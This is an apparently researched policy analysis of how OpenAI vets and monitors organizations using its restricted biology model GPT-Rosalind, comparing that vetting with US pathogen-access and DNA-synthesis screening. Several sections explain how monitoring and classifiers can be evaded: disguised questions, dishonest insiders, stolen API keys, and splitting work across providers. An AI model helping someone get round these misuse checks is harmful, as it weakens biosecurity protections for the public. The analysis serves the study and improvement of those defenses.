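1. A classifier flags the exchange. The analyst already has the answer.
2. OpenAI looks at the account. The company asks about toxins hundreds of times a week, so the subject is normal for it. But its earlier questions were about sequences that customers had ordered, and this one asks for new ones.
3. OpenAI compares the question with the approved purpose. The company said that it would assess DNA orders and did not mention testing its own software, so the question is close to the purpose but outside its wording.
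4. A specialist, if one is available, reviews the exchange. The specialist probably can't tell from the text whether the analyst is honest.
5. OpenAI asks the company for an explanation. The company's safety lead finds the held order and a written plan for the software test, and sends both.

The required safety lead gives OpenAI someone to contact other than the analyst under suspicion. Asking the analyst directly would give a guilty person time to prepare an explanation. But when a company's software sends every question through one API account, OpenAI may see only the company's name, unless the software labels each question with the person who asked it. Without those labels, the company would need its own records to identify the person.

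OpenAI could close the case at this point, or it could do more. It reserves the right to:

- monitor the customer more closely;
- request information;
- narrow or restrict access;
- require the customer to fix a security or governance problem;
- revoke access to GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

OpenAI might reasonably narrow the screening company's access so that only two senior analysts can run such tests. Revoking access would be a serious mistake if the analyst was honest, because suspicious orders would pile up or the company would go back to judging them without the model, and a dangerous one could slip through. But if the analyst was dishonest, each day spent on correspondence gives the analyst another day of access.

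OpenAI doesn't say in the card which findings lead to which response, how quickly it acts, or whether it suspends a customer while it investigates. A company that builds its product around GPT-Rosalind would want to know all three, since its service could stop without warning.

### Detection after the answer

The most serious objection to this arrangement is that closing an account doesn't take back the answers OpenAI has already given. Late detection still has some value, because one answer is rarely enough to make a weapon. A person with an answer still needs materials, a laboratory and usually many attempts, and each failure may lead to another question. If OpenAI had only a 10% chance of recognizing each question as misuse, and the chances were independent, it would catch someone who asked twenty questions about 88% of the time, and could cut off the help before the work was finished.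 Users also know that OpenAI has approved their employer and can ask who sent a question, which should deter some of them.

But the chances of catching each question are unlikely to be independent. If the person disguises the first question well, they will probably disguise the next nineteen in the same way, and OpenAI could miss all of them. The most skilled users may also need the model for only one difficult step, so monitoring is a weaker defense against them than against clumsy users who ask many questions over a long project.

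When a monitor recognizes danger in a question, blocking stops the answer, while the June arrangement only starts a review. OpenAI could reasonably point out that blocking would also miss a well-disguised question, since it too depends on recognizing danger in the text.

### A dishonest insider

If the analyst at the screening company wants to make a toxin, none of the four safeguards works well. The company is genuine, so the access review was right to approve it. The analyst needs the model for work, so least-privilege access doesn't exclude them. The model will refuse only if the analyst reveals the aim or asks for something blatantly harmful. The analyst's questions resemble the company's routine ones, so a reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms from this customer may dismiss a real one too.

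The company is more likely than OpenAI to notice misuse. Every legitimate question about a suspicious sequence should relate to an order or a planned test. If the company's software linked questions to order numbers, a supervisor could check weekly for questions without one. An analyst misusing the access would then have to invent an order, which would also leave a record. The company could also require a second analyst to approve any question about making a protein more harmful or harder to detect.

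OpenAI asks applicants for insider-risk controls, but its public rules do not require these particular measures. A small team might struggle with the second measure. The Ghanaian nonprofit has three analysts, so the person who approves a question could easily be a close friend of the person who asks it.

Full real-time blocking strict enough to stop the analyst's disguised questions would also stop the honest ones, leaving the company no better off than with a general model. Narrow blocking would do some good, because screening orders doesn't require instructions for producing and purifying a toxin.

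### A stolen account

A thief could steal an analyst's password or copy an API key that an engineer left in a shared file. OpenAI's access review offers no protection against this, because the thief never applied for access. Least-privilege access helps a little, because a company that gives five people access to the model instead of thirty has fewer accounts that can be stolen.

OpenAI has published stricter rules for another restricted program, Daybreak Access, which gives organizations advanced models for computer security. Organizations in one of its tiers, Daybreak Red, must make staff use single sign-on, so staff log in through their employer's system and lose access when the employer closes their account there. For API access to its GPT-6 Cyber model, OpenAI by default also requires an allowlist of the internet addresses from which it will accept requests, so someone who stole only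 the API key could not use it from any other address.

OpenAI mentions neither requirement in the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card or on the GPT-Rosalind help page, though it could include them in contracts. An allowlist would cost even a small nonprofit very little, and it would suit sponsored developers particularly well because they use the API and their software usually runs on a few known servers.

Monitoring should work better against a thief than against an insider, because the thief doesn't know the company's habits. The thief may log in from an unfamiliar place, or ask about growing viruses when the company only asks about toxins. OpenAI says it looks for unauthorized access. But speed matters more with a thief, who could prepare fifty questions in advance and send them through the API in a few minutes, so a review the next morning would be too late. OpenAI does not say whether any of its responses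 are automatic.

### A project that drifts

A customer can also move into dangerous work without anyone intending harm. Suppose OpenAI has approved the Ghanaian nonprofit to identify viruses in sewage. At first, its analysts ask only about mutations they have found. After a few months, the health ministry wants to know which variant will spread next, so the analysts start asking about mutations that have not appeared yet. Then they ask which combination of mutations would spread fastest. Each question follows naturally from the one before, but the last is close to the gain-of-function research that OpenAI prohibits.

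OpenAI seeks to monitor for material changes in a customer's use case, deployment of the model, or users, but it does not define "material". A classifier that assesses one question at a time could miss a gradual change, because no single question differs much from the previous week's. Someone would have to compare the customer's current questions with its original application.

That comparison depends on how precisely the nonprofit described its work. If the approved purpose is to identify viruses in sewage samples, a reviewer can see that the analysts have gone beyond it, whereas almost anything would fit "pandemic preparedness". OpenAI's reviewers can therefore make later monitoring easier by insisting on a narrow description at the start, although honest teams will then have to ask for permission more often.

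OpenAI's range of responses suits this case better than the other two. The nonprofit has nothing to hide, so it should answer a request for information honestly. OpenAI could then approve the new work with conditions, or restrict the nonprofit to mutations it has actually found. The public rules do not require customers to report a change of purpose. A short form every six months on how the team uses the model would probably reveal most changes made in good faith.

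## Access tiers, pricing and limits on products, September to November 2026

Between September and November 2026, OpenAI began charging for GPT-Rosalind, divided approved customers into two tiers and released a newer model to only some of them. It also published a rule against using the model in products for outside customers. That rule is in tension with Rosalind Biodefense, because OpenAI wants developers in that program to build tools for other people to use.

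### From a free preview to published prices

OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to organizations worldwide on 3 June and offered those without an Enterprise account a workspace that it managed. It still called the release a research preview, and customers probably paid nothing for it. At the April launch, IT Brief New Zealand reported that, within limits meant to prevent abuse, use during the preview would not consume a customer's existing credits or tokens, the units in which OpenAI bills.

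The preview ended on 11 September, when OpenAI announced that published prices would take effect on 5 October. Organizations still had to pass the trusted-access review.

Biodefense sponsorship became more valuable when the new prices took effect on 5 October, because sponsored developers use the model for free. Before then, ordinary approved customers may have paid nothing either, although the April terms may not have covered the API. The hypothetical nonprofit in Ghana would send fragments from every sewage sample to the model, so without sponsorship its bill would grow with each treatment plant it added.

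### Free seats for university laboratories

On 15 October, OpenAI introduced the Rosalind Academic Plan, which offers a US university laboratory up to 30 free seats (individual accounts) on OpenAI's Business Standard plan for 12 months, according to Sina Finance (2026). The first phase excludes the API, which suggests that OpenAI may add it later.

The scientist who runs the laboratory, or a designated lead, applies on its behalf and manages its members' access. If the university has an Enterprise agreement with OpenAI, the laboratory applies through the university instead. Some universities manage access centrally. The IT department at Washington University in St. Louis, for example, announced that it would offer GPT-Rosalind to researchers in a dedicated workspace, with onboarding instructions and guidance on responsible use.

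Central management has a security advantage over laboratories managing their own seats, because a computing department can close a departing student's account even if the supervisor forgets. OpenAI's approval of one laboratory does not give the rest of its university access, which limits how far a mistake can spread. OpenAI's Enterprise privacy arrangements do not automatically cover the Academic Plan, so a laboratory with patient records would have to check the plan's terms before using those records.

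### The Research and Discovery tiers

OpenAI had divided approved access into a Research tier and a Discovery tier by about 1 November, when it last updated its GPT-Rosalind help page. OpenAI decides which tier an organization qualifies for based on its application.

OpenAI describes Discovery as support for everyday scientific work: reviewing literature, analyzing data, writing scientific code, interpreting laboratory protocols and planning experiments. Discovery customers get GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with tier-specific safeguards and are monitored more strictly than Research customers. OpenAI lists laboratory troubleshooting among the uses of the GPT-Rosalind family, but not in its description of Discovery. A Discovery customer might therefore get less help with a failed virus culture, though OpenAI does not say so explicitly.

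The Research tier is for "frontier biological work". It includes GPT-Rosalind-6 and a version of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 that Discovery customers can't use. Since both tiers have a form of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the tiers seem to differ at least as much in safeguards as in the knowledge their models contain. An organization needs another review and a new approval to move from Discovery to Research.

Discovery customers don't get a discount for the tighter restrictions. They pay the existing GPT-Rosalind-5.5 rates, while GPT-Rosalind-6 has rates of its own.

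The tiers improve on a single yes-or-no decision because stricter monitoring partly makes up for knowing less about a customer. Suppose OpenAI's reviewers believe the Ghanaian nonprofit is honest but doubt that twelve people can maintain good insider-risk controls. With only one level of access, they would have to reject a useful team or trust it with everything. Instead, they can put it in Discovery and monitor it more closely.

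A middle option could make approval too easy. A reviewer who would have rejected a doubtful applicant in June might now place it in Discovery, and OpenAI could end up with many more customers it only partly trusts. Whether this raises the overall risk depends on how much misuse the Discovery safeguards prevent. OpenAI has not described those safeguards on its help page, nor has it published what an organization must show to qualify for Research.

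### GPT-Rosalind-6 and real-time blocking

On 11 September, OpenAI promised that all eligible organizations would continue to get the latest Rosalind models as it released them. Seven weeks later, it made GPT-Rosalind-6 available only to a "limited set" of approved Research organizations. The two statements are consistent if OpenAI counts only those organizations as eligible for the new model, but a customer who read the September announcement would probably have expected wider access.

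Research organizations can use GPT-Rosalind-6 in Codex and in a part of ChatGPT called Work, but not in the Chat tab. In Enterprise workspaces, the model is off for the first two weeks unless an administrator turns it on for approved users, which gives the administrator time to decide who needs it. This applies even to customers that already have Research approval.

In the GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum of 30 October, OpenAI again lists customer review among its safeguards, now under the heading "Trust-based access". Separate headings cover model behavior and system safeguards, and biological and chemical safeguards. System safeguards are normally measures outside the model, such as automated monitors, so they could include the real-time blocking that OpenAI left out in June, but the heading is too general to establish that OpenAI added it. The help page doesn't settle this, because it doesn't mention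 blocking for either tier.

GPT-Rosalind-6 may therefore run with blocking, even though GPT-Rosalind-5.5 ran without it at its release. OpenAI may also have introduced blocking only for Discovery customers, since they have their own safeguards. Starting with them would be sensible because they do more routine work and would probably lose less from an occasional interrupted answer.

### From application to working access

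An organization has to complete several steps before anyone can use the model:

1. An authorized member signs in, selects the organization and completes its verification. This person does not have to be an administrator.
2. The member describes the research and its intended use, reviews the options for handling data, and submits the application.
3. OpenAI reviews the application and decides which access the organization qualifies for.
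4. A verified owner or administrator accepts the terms, acknowledges the prices and authorizes activation for the correct organization.
5. Once activation is complete, the organization invites its approved users to the workspace and checks that each has permission to use the model.

The fourth step makes it harder for an employee to get access to the model without the employer's knowledge. It may not help in a small organization, where the applicant may also be the administrator. OpenAI does not state that these must be two different people.

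API access needs separate approval, and approval of an organization's ChatGPT account doesn't cover the account it uses for its software. API approval for an older GPT-Rosalind model doesn't by itself cover GPT-Rosalind-6, the newest model. A screening company that wants to build GPT-Rosalind-6 into its software must therefore qualify for the Research tier and get API approval that includes that model.

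These separate approvals limit the damage from one bad decision. An organization that OpenAI wrongly approved for ChatGPT could ask questions by hand but couldn't automatically send thousands through the API. OpenAI also does not offer GPT-Rosalind through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models from several companies. This probably makes it easier for OpenAI to apply the same checks to everyone.

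### Trusted access to general models

On its June form for organizations that want to use its general models for biology, OpenAI permits biomedical research, vaccine and drug development, public-health work and biosecurity, among other uses. The research must fit the organization's mission. OpenAI does not say on the form which safeguards it relaxes for approved organizations, so applicants can't tell how the models' answers would compare with those in the Discovery tier.

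The form contains the full legal terms, some of which are more specific than OpenAI's public rules for GPT-Rosalind. Customers must tell OpenAI about material changes to the information they submitted. A new purpose would count if it changed the description in the application. Customers must also report any suspected unauthorized access, misuse or breach of the terms within 24 hours. If an engineer at the screening company discovered on Friday evening that an API key had been stolen, the company would have to report it by Saturday evening, even if it was still investigating.

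OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. The customer must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party wins a claim over use of the approved login credentials that violated the terms. The wording seems broad enough to include use by someone who stole the credentials. A large drugmaker could insure itself against such a claim, but a twelve-person nonprofit might not survive one. Government bodies that cannot legally accept this duty are exempt.

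OpenAI may impose similar duties in its GPT-Rosalind contracts, since it would be odd to demand less from customers with the more permissive model. If OpenAI published those contracts, as it did the terms for its general models, readers could see whether GPT-Rosalind customers have to report a change of purpose.

### Four routes compared

| Route | Eligibility | Cost | Model | API use | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
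| Biodefense sponsorship | Qualified teams worldwide with a defensive project | Free API use | GPT-Rosalind, with no version or tier specified | Included | Review of the project, biosecurity and security, and probably the ordinary customer review |
| Institutional access | Eligible organizations worldwide with Enterprise or Business agreements | Published prices since 5 October | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 or GPT-Rosalind-6, depending on approval | Separate approval, for internal use only | Verification, review of governance and intended use, and final acceptance by an owner or administrator |
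| Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities without an Enterprise agreement | Up to 30 free seats for 12 months | GPT-Rosalind | Not included | The plan's own eligibility and verification requirements |
| Trusted access to general models | Organizations whose biology research fits their mission | Not stated on the form | OpenAI's general models | Not stated on the form | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply and insider-risk controls |

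The Ghanaian nonprofit could not use the Academic Plan, because it is neither a university laboratory nor in the United States. If OpenAI rejected its Biodefense proposal, it could apply for paid institutional access or try the general models. An American epidemiology laboratory could analyze its data now with free academic seats, and apply for sponsorship only if it wanted to turn the analysis into software.

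### Sponsored products and the internal-use rule

OpenAI wants Rosalind Biodefense teams to make usable products and to license or distribute them, so a sponsored team should be building something that people outside the team can use.

On its help page, OpenAI permits API use only for approved internal research tools, workflows and applications. It excludes customer-facing products and external commercial applications "at this time". It also tells customers not to give outsiders access to the model through a product, API, agent or service. A nonprofit's free tool might not count as commercial, but it would still be customer-facing if DNA manufacturers used it directly.

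The restriction makes sense because the model's safety depends mainly on who can use it. If a screening company added a box where its customers could type questions to GPT-Rosalind, hundreds of people could use the model even though OpenAI had vetted only the company.

The May announcement, the application page and the help page contain no exception for sponsored developers. These developers probably have private terms that allow some products. OpenAI chose Fourth Eon Biosecurity knowing that the company provides screening to laboratories and other businesses, so it would make little sense to sponsor this work and then forbid the result. OpenAI may instead permit only testing for now and decide about a public launch later. The words "at this time" are consistent with that, and Fourth Eon spoke only of testing in May.

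If no exception exists, a screening service would have to keep its customers from using GPT-Rosalind directly. If a manufacturer sent the hypothetical screening company a suspicious order, an analyst there could query the model, check the answer and write an assessment. This looks like internal use, although OpenAI might still consider a paid service an external commercial application. This process would also be slow. At fifteen minutes per order, five analysts working seven and a half hours each could assess 150 orders a day, and a manufacturer with an urgent order on Saturday might have to wait until Monday.

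The company could instead install its software at each manufacturer and have the manufacturer obtain its own approval for GPT-Rosalind. Only vetted organizations would then use the model. But small manufacturers might not qualify or want to pay, and a screening tool does the most good where a manufacturer's existing checks are poor.

A third approach is to use GPT-Rosalind only while developing the software. The model could help scientists collect evidence about known toxins and write explanations for the software to reuse, so the finished product would not need the model. This approach would comply most clearly with the rule, and the product would keep working if OpenAI withdrew access. It would help less with a new protein design that nobody had assessed in advance, which is one of the cases Fourth Eon wants to handle.

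Switching to a general model might solve the problem if its ordinary API terms allow such a product. Trusted access for biology is a less certain solution. Its terms include biosecurity and don't explicitly ban customer-facing products, but they cover only "institutionally authorized biology research activities", and a commercial screening service may not count as research. The general model may still refuse to discuss the most worrying orders.

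OpenAI could make a narrow exception without defeating the rule's purpose. A sponsored product could accept a DNA sequence and the details of an order, but no typed questions, and return a short assessment to a trained reviewer. The developer would need to know its customers and limit repeated submissions of similar sequences, so that a dishonest customer could not keep testing altered versions to find ones that pass. If OpenAI published these conditions, applicants would also know what kind of product they may build before they spend months on it.

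The rule would also limit what the Ghanaian nonprofit can share. If a health department in Peru downloaded the nonprofit's published code, the most useful part wouldn't work until the department had its own approval for GPT-Rosalind.

### What sponsored developers receive, and whether applications remain open

OpenAI has not published which tier sponsored developers belong to. The Research tier would suit a screening company better than the Discovery tier, because the company's analysts need frank answers about toxins and their routine questions would probably set off many alerts under Discovery's stricter monitoring. A new team with untested security controls might belong in Discovery. OpenAI may decide case by case, as it does for institutional customers.

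The model version that sponsored teams use is also uncertain, because OpenAI offers applicants "free GPT‑Rosalind API use" without naming one. Sponsored teams started with the April model, the only one then available, but OpenAI has promised them later models, so they may well have switched since. To use GPT-Rosalind-6, they would presumably need Research approval and API approval that covers the model, unless OpenAI has separate rules for sponsored teams.

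Free seats for academic laboratories last 12 months, but OpenAI has published no term for Biodefense sponsorship. The missing term matters more for a working public-health tool than for a research project. If a health ministry came to rely on the Ghanaian nonprofit's alerts and the sponsorship ended, the nonprofit would have to pay the published API prices or rebuild its software around another model.

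The program was probably still accepting applications in late November. OpenAI still presented it as active on its product page, and said on the application page that it would review applications on a rolling basis and gave no closing date.

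## How the vetting compares with other controls in biology and AI

Since 2003, the US government has run security checks on people who handle dangerous pathogens, and many companies that make DNA to order check their customers. Like OpenAI, both have to find a few dangerous people among many honest ones. But the government approves each person as well as the laboratory, and outsiders have more power to examine how well these older checks work.

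### Security checks in pathogen laboratories

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates US laboratories that keep pathogens and toxins that can severely harm people, animals or crops, such as anthrax bacteria and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it. A laboratory has to register, and can't give anyone access to these materials until the program has approved that person, according to the program's *FAQ*. The rule covers anyone who could get hold of the material, so a cleaner who could open the freezer needs either approval or an approved escort.

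The applicant provides fingerprints and fills in a form, and the FBI searches its records for legally disqualifying facts. These include a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, illegal drug use, a dishonorable discharge from the military and membership in a terrorist organization. CDC or the Department of Agriculture then decides. Approval lasts at most three years, and either agency can cancel it sooner if it learns something new. A rejected applicant has 180 days to appeal in writing but stays barred during the appeal.

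The Federal Select Agent Program also publishes its figures in an annual report. In 2024 it granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and barred 18 people, seven of them because they were in the country illegally. At the end of that year, 8,902 people at 230 organizations had access. The program had carried out 196 inspections and told the FBI about 14 matters that might need investigating.

Eighteen refusals don't show how many dangerous people the check stops, because people with a disqualifying record may never apply. A records search also can't detect a new intention to do harm. For the most dangerous materials, called Tier 1, employers therefore have to assess each person's suitability themselves, before and during access. Colleagues can report concerns, and the Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* encourages employers to let people step away voluntarily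 for a time, for instance during a long illness. Employers may offer an internal appeal but don't have to.

If OpenAI copied this system, someone outside the hypothetical screening company would have to approve each of its five analysts by name and renew that approval every three years. OpenAI currently lets the company decide whom to approve. Individual approval would probably catch a few people whom an employer had failed to check, but not an analyst with a clean record.

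A check like the FBI's would also be hard to extend abroad. The FBI check requires the person to be physically in the United States with a valid visa or other legal status, so the Ghanaian nonprofit's analysts couldn't undergo it in Accra. OpenAI would have to find an equivalent in each country, and some governments keep poor records or might use the request to harass a scientist they dislike.

### Customer checks by DNA makers

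On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national screening policy for DNA makers, replacing a 2024 framework. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must send every order of 50 or more DNA letters through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

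DNA suppliers check both the customer and each order. Under the 2024 framework, judging whether an order was legitimate meant looking at the individual buyer as well as the institution, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The supplier checks the sequence in each new order and decides whether to ship. It is less clear how often a supplier must verify a known customer again, or whether a refused buyer can appeal. A refused buyer can try another supplier, which helps honest and dishonest laboratories alike.

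Until now, the government has relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they screened properly. NIST will instead red-team the suppliers and screeners, testing them as an attacker would. The health department will keep a public list of qualifying suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Customers can also lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise their staff.

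OpenAI's vetting of GPT-Rosalind customers resembles DNA screening before this change, because OpenAI designs the check, runs it and reports that it is adequate. If Fourth Eon wants to screen orders for federally funded buyers, its software will presumably have to pass NIST's tests. The government would then be testing that software, which was built with GPT-Rosalind, more thoroughly than anyone outside OpenAI is known to have tested OpenAI's vetting.

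The new policy still has a large gap because privately funded laboratories and companies can buy from suppliers that don't screen. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to require every supplier to screen. In June, researchers, national security experts and former White House officials asked for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

Someone can also split a dangerous sequence among several suppliers so that none sees the whole. Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, recommends a third-party database that could recognize the pieces without showing one supplier another's orders. AI companies have a similar weakness. A person could ask GPT-Rosalind about one step of a project and a competitor's model about the next, and each company would see only its own part. A shared database of suspicious accounts would help, but if one company wrongly flagged a scientist,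 that scientist could lose access everywhere.

### Restricted access at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic started from stricter defaults. When it strengthened its biological safeguards in May 2025, beginning with Claude Opus 4, it added automated blocking and allowed exemptions for vetted customers with legitimate dual-use work. This is closer to OpenAI's earlier Special Access Program than to GPT-Rosalind, because customers ask for exemptions from restrictions on a general model.

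Google DeepMind's best-known restricted biology model, AlphaFold 3, predicts the structures that proteins form with other molecules. In November 2024, Google DeepMind published the code but withheld the trained model. Academics can apply for the model if they agree not to use it commercially, and Google grants access at its sole discretion. The restriction protects Google's business as well as public safety. OpenAI can monitor how people use its model, but Google can't do the same because approved scientists run AlphaFold 3 on their own computers.

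Like OpenAI, each company decides for itself whom to admit. Both may have changed their arrangements since, and it is unclear how either rechecks approved users, handles appeals or lets outsiders audit its decisions. The comparison with the two older systems is more informative.

| | Dangerous pathogens in the US | DNA orders under the 2026 policy | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the check | Each person and the laboratory | The customer and each order | The organization and its intended use, plus the ID of its representative |
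| Who decides | CDC or the Department of Agriculture, after an FBI records search | The supplier, with a NIST-verified screener | OpenAI |
| Later checks | New approval at least every three years, and inspections | A sequence check on every order | Monitoring of use, with no published renewal date |
| Appeals | In writing within 180 days | Unclear | Available for some identity checks, unclear for the wider review |
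| Who audits the gatekeeper | Government auditors and inspectors general | NIST | No confirmed outside audit of the vetting |

### Proposals for managed access

Several published proposals would match the strictness of a check to the danger of what the user receives. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework for biological AI tools, discussed earlier, does this for whole tools. Hopkins describes a similar idea, called Data Access Levels, for the data used to train them. Anyone could download harmless data, while more sensitive data would require proof of identity or accreditation. GISAID, an international database of influenza viruses, provides a precedent by verifying that its users are legitimate.

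OpenAI's Discovery and Research tiers resemble Data Access Levels, but they sort customers rather than material. If OpenAI sorted the material, the Ghanaian nonprofit could ask freely about harmless fragments in sewage and would need special approval only for questions about what makes a virus spread. This would suit a small team well, but OpenAI would need software that reliably separates the two kinds of question, and ChatGPT agent's monitor raised many false alarms when OpenAI tested it on difficult cases.

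Hopkins also commends the Five Safes, a framework for judging whether the project, people, setting, data and outputs are each safe. The planners of a US national research computing program adopted it for sensitive data. In the Biodefense program, OpenAI examines the project directly and asks about the setting. It relies largely on each user's employer to vet the people, and for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 it reviewed questionable outputs only after the user had received them.

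### A calculation with 1,000 applicants

A hypothetical example helps show what OpenAI's vetting would have to achieve and why counting refusals would be a poor way to measure it. Suppose 1,000 organizations apply for GPT-Rosalind and two of them are malicious. Suppose also that the vetting stops 90% of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 10% of the others.

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
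|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2 | 998 | 1,000 |
| Refused | 1.8 | 99.8 | 101.6 |
| Approved | 0.2 | 898.2 | 898.4 |

These are averages over many such groups of applicants, so 0.2 means that a malicious organization would get in with about one group in five. The vetting has reduced the share of malicious organizations from one in 500 applicants to about one in 4,500 approved customers. But OpenAI has also turned away about 55 legitimate organizations for each malicious one it stopped.

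If the reviewers instead refused 100 of the 1,000 applicants at random, they would on average stop 0.2 malicious organizations and admit 1.8, nine times as many as before. OpenAI would report almost the same number of refusals in both cases, 100 instead of 102. The public therefore could not tell which kind of vetting OpenAI had, even if it truthfully announced that it had rejected a tenth of all applicants.

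OpenAI would have to test the reviewers to estimate what share of malicious applicants they catch. It could commission outsiders to submit applications from invented shell companies and laboratories with false safety records, then count how many are approved. Twenty such applications would be a start, but they would give only a rough estimate. If the reviewers caught 18, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

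Wrongful refusals need a different test, because a refused applicant looks the same in OpenAI's statistics whether honest or dishonest. Independent reviewers could reread a random sample of refused applications and say which they would have approved.

OpenAI would therefore need to publish at least these figures:

- how many organizations applied, and how many it approved and refused, by region and size;
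- how many test applications it received, and how many its reviewers caught;
- how many refusals independent reviewers would have reversed;
- how many people have access through approved organizations, and how many lost it because of misuse.

There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets goals for DNA screening by 2030 that include "strategic ambiguity", meaning that an attacker shouldn't be able to work out which suppliers might let an order through. OpenAI could preserve this ambiguity by publishing totals and keeping the successful test applications private. The paper's other goals show that a gatekeeper can set targets for both kinds of error. It wants 90% of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and genetic material to stay cheap and easy to buy for legitimate customers.

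### From organizations to individual users

The calculation so far treats each organization as one person. If each of the 898 legitimate organizations that OpenAI approved gives ten employees access, nearly 9,000 people have it, about as many as the pathogen program had approved at the end of 2024. If one in 5,000 of them wants to do harm, there are on average 1.8 malicious users inside honest organizations, compared with 0.2 malicious organizations.

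In this example, most of the remaining risk comes from malicious insiders, whom OpenAI's review doesn't cover. Even if better reviewers kept out every malicious organization, the 1.8 insiders would remain. OpenAI could reduce the risk more by asking customers to give access to five people instead of ten, which would halve the number of insiders if everyone poses the same risk. The real rate of malicious employees is unknown and may be far lower, but it would have to be below about one in 45,000 before malicious organizations became the larger problem.

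The pathogen program is based on the opposite assumption, that a good laboratory can employ a dangerous person. It can check everyone because it deals with only 230 organizations, all within the FBI's reach. OpenAI wants many more customers in many more countries. A less burdensome compromise would be to require individual approval only for the Research tier, or only for people who ask about making an agent more harmful.

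### The case against gating

The 100 wrongly refused applicants are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose that 800 of the legitimate applicants come from large institutions in rich countries and 198 from small laboratories or poorer countries. If the vetting wrongly refuses 5% of the first group and 30% of the second, it turns away 40 applicants from the first and about 59 from the second. The overall rate is still about 10%, so OpenAI could meet an accuracy target while excluding 30% of the applicants with the fewest alternatives.

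A gap like this could arise without prejudice, because a large university already has a security office, a misconduct hotline and lawyers to read the contract. A small laboratory may be just as careful but have none of these. It also loses more when OpenAI refuses it access. Hopkins points out that shortages of computing power and data most affect smaller research groups and startups, which often can't afford to train large models. A rich drugmaker that OpenAI rejected could perhaps build its own model.

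This is a problem for security as well as fairness. The people best placed to spot the next Ebola outbreak may well work in a small laboratory near where it starts. If a defensive program mostly admits institutions in Maryland and California, the people responding in the first weeks of an epidemic could lack its tools. Critics can add that restricting access achieves little, because OpenAI's best general model showed about as much knowledge as GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in the June tests.

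Even so, the argument doesn't justify admitting everyone. Refusing 55 honest laboratories to stop one malicious organization may be worthwhile if that organization could kill thousands of people rather than just steal a trade secret, although most malicious users would probably fail to make a weapon even with the model's help. Lowering security standards for poorer countries wouldn't be a good remedy either, because an attacker could set up a shell company wherever the standard was lowest.

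It would be better to reduce the harm a refusal does. The pathogen program lets an unapproved visitor into a restricted area with an approved escort, and OpenAI could try something similar. A university in Accra that had passed the full review could send the nonprofit's questions to GPT-Rosalind, check the answers and pass on what was safe. The nonprofit would get most of the benefit, and a larger institution would be responsible for security. OpenAI would first have to relax its rule against giving outsiders access through an approved customer. OpenAI could also pay for a small team's security improvements as part of a sponsorship, which would probably cost less than the model use it already gives away.

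### Outside scrutiny of OpenAI's vetting

The pathogen program has outside auditors. An inspection by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI group that does the records searches had effective management controls. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a later report by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the program was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversees, because some belong to the same departments that run it. GAO also reported gaps in staffing and training, and concerns that inspections might not target the riskiest work. It made 11 recommendations, and both departments agreed with them.

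GAO judged the program on five elements of effective oversight: independence, the ability to perform reviews, technical expertise, transparency and the authority to enforce rules. OpenAI does best on enforcement, since it can cut off a customer whenever it likes. It has some ability to review customers, because it can often see their questions, but it has announced no inspections of their laboratories or offices. It has not disclosed its reviewers' expertise. It is weakest on independence, because it sells access to paying customers, benefits from the good publicity of sponsored ones, and judges its own decisions to admit both.

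OpenAI invites outsiders to examine its models. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that check OpenAI's claims about "critical safety capabilities and mitigations". This definition could include the vetting, which is the main mitigation for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, but the assessments that OpenAI has publicized concern how models and their safeguards behave.

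These assessors also work under conditions that a government auditor would not accept. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before publication. Some review was reasonable because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. But an audit of customer vetting would be most valuable if it reported embarrassing mistakes, and if OpenAI had to approve the text, readers could not be sure that those mistakes had been left in.

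Two newer arrangements might let outsiders examine the vetting. OpenAI introduced embedded assessments in November 2026, and the name suggests that outside evaluators work alongside its own staff. Evaluators in that position could read application files, which can't be examined by prompting a model. In December, Reuters reported that OpenAI and five other companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. Those standards might cover customer vetting, which is arguably an internal control.

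Neither arrangement has been shown to cover customer vetting. An auditor could examine model testing and computer security without reading any applications for GPT-Rosalind. The standards due in January could prevent this if they explicitly include customer vetting and give auditors access to both approved and refused applications. They would also need to protect auditors' independence. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it, among the risks for DNA screening. AI companies that choose and pay their own auditors could create a similar problem.
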